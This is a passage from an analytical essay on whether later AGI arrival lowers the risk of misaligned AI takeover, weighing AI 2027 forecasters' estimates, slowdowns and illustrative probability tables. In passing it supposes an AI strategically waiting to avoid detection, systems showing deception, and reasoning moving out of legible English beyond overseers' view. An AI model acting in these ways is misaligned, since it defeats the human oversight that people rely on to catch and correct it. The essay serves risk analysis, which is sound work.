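A frightening accident might also make governments act. Alexander gave a 50% chance that, before the point of no return, there would be a "warning shot", meaning an AI disaster or near-disaster that scares people about AI as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 scared them about terrorism. He thought longer timelines would allow more warning shots, which would make both a pause and successful alignment more likely. But AI might become superintelligent inside a company before anyone has given it control of anything important, in which case it would be clever enough to wait and there would be no warning shot.

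Lifland's point that late coding automation tends to go with a slow takeoff is different because it does not depend on anyone using the extra time well. The slower takeoff could matter more than the delay, because an extra year after researchers have seen signs of deception in a powerful system is probably more useful than one before. They can study the system that worries them and show the evidence to people who doubted it.

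But this argument applies only when the delay comes from AI being harder to build. If a company starts a year late because it loses a court case or runs short of electricity, the delay isn't evidence about how difficult the rest of the research is. Its takeoff could be just as fast as it would have been a year earlier.

### Why it might not be

Companies could also buy more chips in those years. An AI that automates research in 2033 could have far more computing power than one that does so in 2027, so a late start could still lead to a fast takeoff. But Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that companies would not be able to keep multiplying their training compute at recent rates for more than a couple of years. If he is right, each year of delay in the 2030s would add proportionally less computing power than a year of delay now.

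Better algorithms would also spread. Alexander thought they would eventually make it too easy for small groups beyond the control of the United States and China to race ahead, which was one reason he preferred a slowdown to a complete stop. If AGI arrives late, governments may therefore have more developers to watch, and the risk might depend most on the least careful of them.

A later date also gives competitors time to catch up, which could ruin the main safety plan at some companies. Kokotajlo said that a significant group of employees hope to win the race so that they can use their lead for safety when the work becomes dangerous. OpenBrain does roughly this in AI 2027's slowdown ending, and it works, but Kokotajlo still called it "an incredibly terrifying path." If three companies were level in 2030, none would have a lead to use, and they would have to agree to slow down together. A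 close race would at least make it harder for one company to seize power, but that is a separate danger from misaligned takeover.

Governance has not reliably improved with time either. AI Futures Project's January 2026 reply about p(doom) described mostly bad governance news since 2022. If the next four years go the same way, an alignment team in 2030 could know much more than one in 2026 but have less influence over what its company does.

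Delay could even increase the risk by making AI harder to supervise. Current models do much of their reasoning in English, which Kokotajlo called a gift for science because researchers can compare how an AI thinks with how they meant it to think. People in the industry told his team that this would probably end within a few years, as companies found ways for AI to reason more efficiently in long lists of numbers. He said every year without this change is good news. But an AGI built in 2033 may be less likely to reason in English than one built in 2027.

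Finally, researchers might not solve the problem. If aligning superintelligence requires an idea that nobody is close to having, two or three extra years of work on current methods will make little difference. Alexander expected even a deliberate pause to help alignment only a little.

None of these arguments includes a measurement. The case for lower risk seems convincing for a delay of ten or twenty years, which would allow several generations of research and several changes of government. It is much weaker for the two- or three-year delay in the 2025 revisions. The gentle decline in risk therefore looks more plausible than the steep one, unless people deliberately use the extra time to make AI safer.

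### What Kokotajlo reportedly said about arrival after 2030

In his response to AI 2027, Max Harms of MIRI reported that Kokotajlo was much less pessimistic about superintelligence developed after 2030 than before it. Harms agreed, and thought humanity would probably be safe if it reached 2050 without handing the planet over to AI or causing some other huge disaster. He thought people should push hard to slow AI down for this reason. In reply to the old objection that waiting would leave researchers stuck without powerful AI systems to study, he argued that this might once have been true, but that they can now do useful alignment work on existing models.

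Harms wrote that he thought Kokotajlo had said this on Liv Boeree's Win-Win podcast. Win-Win Podcast's *#39* (2025) is an interview with Kokotajlo that came out on 3 April 2025, the same day as AI 2027, so it is the likely source. Its published outline includes a discussion of deception and misalignment and ends with "rapid fire predictions", but does not mention a difference between arrival before and after 2030. The claim therefore rests on Harms's memory. It also includes no numbers, and "much less" could describe many different curves.

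Kokotajlo's public estimates are a weak check. In April 2025, when his median for AGI was 2028, he put p(doom) at about 70%. According to the summary of his 80,000 Hours interview from 9 September 2025, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, he gave a 25–30% chance of ending up in one of the good futures, which leaves 70–75% for the others. By then his median was the end of 2029. His estimate of the danger stayed level or rose slightly while his date moved more than a year later.

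This looks inconsistent with what Harms reported, but the expected change is small. For example, if Kokotajlo were much less pessimistic about arrival after 2030, with conditional risks of 90%, 80% and 40%, his total would fall only from 70% with the April shares to 66% with shares halfway between April's and January's. Nobody could detect a four-point change in numbers that he rounds to the nearest five or ten. He also told 80,000 Hours not to take his figure too seriously, because he had no detailed model behind it. Both of his figures probably include dictatorship, a risk that may depend on timing in a different way.

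Under the same assumptions, his total would be 62% with the shares from January 2026 and 77% with those from November. If Harms remembered correctly, Kokotajlo should have become noticeably more worried during 2026.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Because the November 2026 dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, a forecaster has to combine two cases to get the actual chance that AGI arrives by a given date:

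chance of arrival = (chance of no slowdown × chance of arrival without one) + (chance of a slowdown × chance of arrival despite it)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 25% chance of a serious slowdown before AGI arrives, and that the slowdown would change the arrival shares from 50%, 30% and 20% to 10%, 20% and 70%.

| | AGI by end of 2027 | 2028 to 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
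| No slowdown (75% likely) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Slowdown (25% likely) | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Combined | 40% | 27.5% | 32.5% |

The combined shares are close to those for April 2025, and so are the totals, 67.5% and about 52%. A one-in-four chance of a slowdown would therefore cancel most of the effect of the new dates. But a fair comparison would adjust both sets of forecasts for slowdowns, because the April forecasts for a superhuman coder left them out too. These figures therefore don't show that the forecast has hardly changed since April 2025.

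This calculation also assumes that a late AGI carries the same risk whether the delay came from a slowdown or from technical difficulty. That is probably wrong. A slowdown in which companies spend years testing each generation of AI should lower the conditional risk further. Alexander described how a slowdown could go badly, by giving the lead to countries that had not joined, building up unused computing power that made later progress very fast, or calming the public without slowing AI much. In the example with the gentle decline, the total risk without a slowdown is 71%. If the risk with a slowdown is 30%, the combined total falls to 61%. If a bad agreement raises that risk to 80%, the combined total rises to 73%.

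Alexander gave a well-designed pause a 40% chance of happening. His description fits a 23% risk of doom without a pause and 18% allowing for the possibility of one. If those are his estimates, he must put the risk given a pause at about 10%, less than half the risk without one, since (0.6 × 23) + (0.4 × 10.5) = 18.

Some of that difference does not come from the pause itself, because Alexander thinks pauses are more likely in worlds where alignment would have a better chance anyway. A government that imposed a pause in a randomly chosen world should expect a smaller benefit. His 40% also cannot be used directly in the November forecast, because it is the chance of a pause at any time before the point of no return, which he expects to be years away. A forecast for 2027 needs the chance that a slowdown starts within months.

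The team's later scenario, *AI 2040*, describes the kind of delay that would make a steep decline in risk believable. In the summary by Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions and spend a cautious decade solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and making sure that people can still reverse course. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040. But Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario assumes the government does what the team recommends. It therefore supports a low risk of takeover if superintelligence arrives in 2040 after such a deal, but gives much less reason to expect a low risk if the delay happens because every company ran out of money in 2031.

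### Whether the estimates should have followed the dates

A critic could argue that the team's takeover estimates cannot have come from its forecast, because the few it published barely moved when its dates moved later and then earlier. That conclusion is true, since the team expected misalignment before the project began and had no model behind its takeover estimates. Trusting the timelines model is therefore no reason to trust the 70% estimate.

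But the unchanged total does not prove it. Someone who had carefully estimated the risk for each period and found it about the same in all of them would also have kept the same total. Someone who expected the risk to decline gently from one period to the next would have lowered the total by about 5 points in 2025. Other news could have hidden or exaggerated a change of that size. Technical progress that lowered the conditional risk by 5 points in every period would have lowered the total by as much as the whole 2025 revision, and bad news about governance could have cancelled the change.

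The evidence behind a new date can also change the conditional risk directly. METR's report in November 2026 made the authors expect automated research sooner, and it was also some evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. A faster takeoff would make arrival in 2027 more dangerous than the authors thought when they considered such an early arrival unlikely. In the example, raising the conditional risk for that period from 80% to 85% adds another 2.5 percentage points to the November total. The tables change the dates but keep the conditional risks fixed, which is a simplification.

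It is correct to reply to the critic that the difficulty of giving a superintelligence the right goals does not depend on the year, and that METR's measurements of Anthropic's progress cannot settle how hard it is. But the probability of takeover also depends on how much of the problem people have solved by the time they need the answer. Lifland and colleagues think this matters. They wrote that companies are "not on track" to align a superhuman AI researcher, a judgment that depends on how much time the companies have. They also called for a pause, which would make little sense as a way of reducing the risk if extra time did nothing. In 2022, Lifland wrote that an earlier date should slightly raise his estimate of AI doom.

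So the authors cannot use this reply to explain a risk estimate that stays the same whatever the dates. They could reasonably say that a deliberate pause reduces the risk much more than an accidental delay of the same length. If so, the 2025 revision should have lowered their estimates only slightly, because nothing about it suggested that companies or governments would use the extra years well.

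The November revision is a better test because it moved 30 percentage points of probability into the earliest period, whereas 20 moved out in 2025. An author who believed in the steep decline should have raised their total takeover probability by 18 points, enough to notice even in rough estimates. The authors described the situation in much more urgent terms but did not publish new takeover probabilities. Each author could settle how far their risk estimate depends on the dates by giving the probability of misaligned takeover if AGI arrives by the end of 2027, if it arrives between 2028 and 2030, and if it arrives later.
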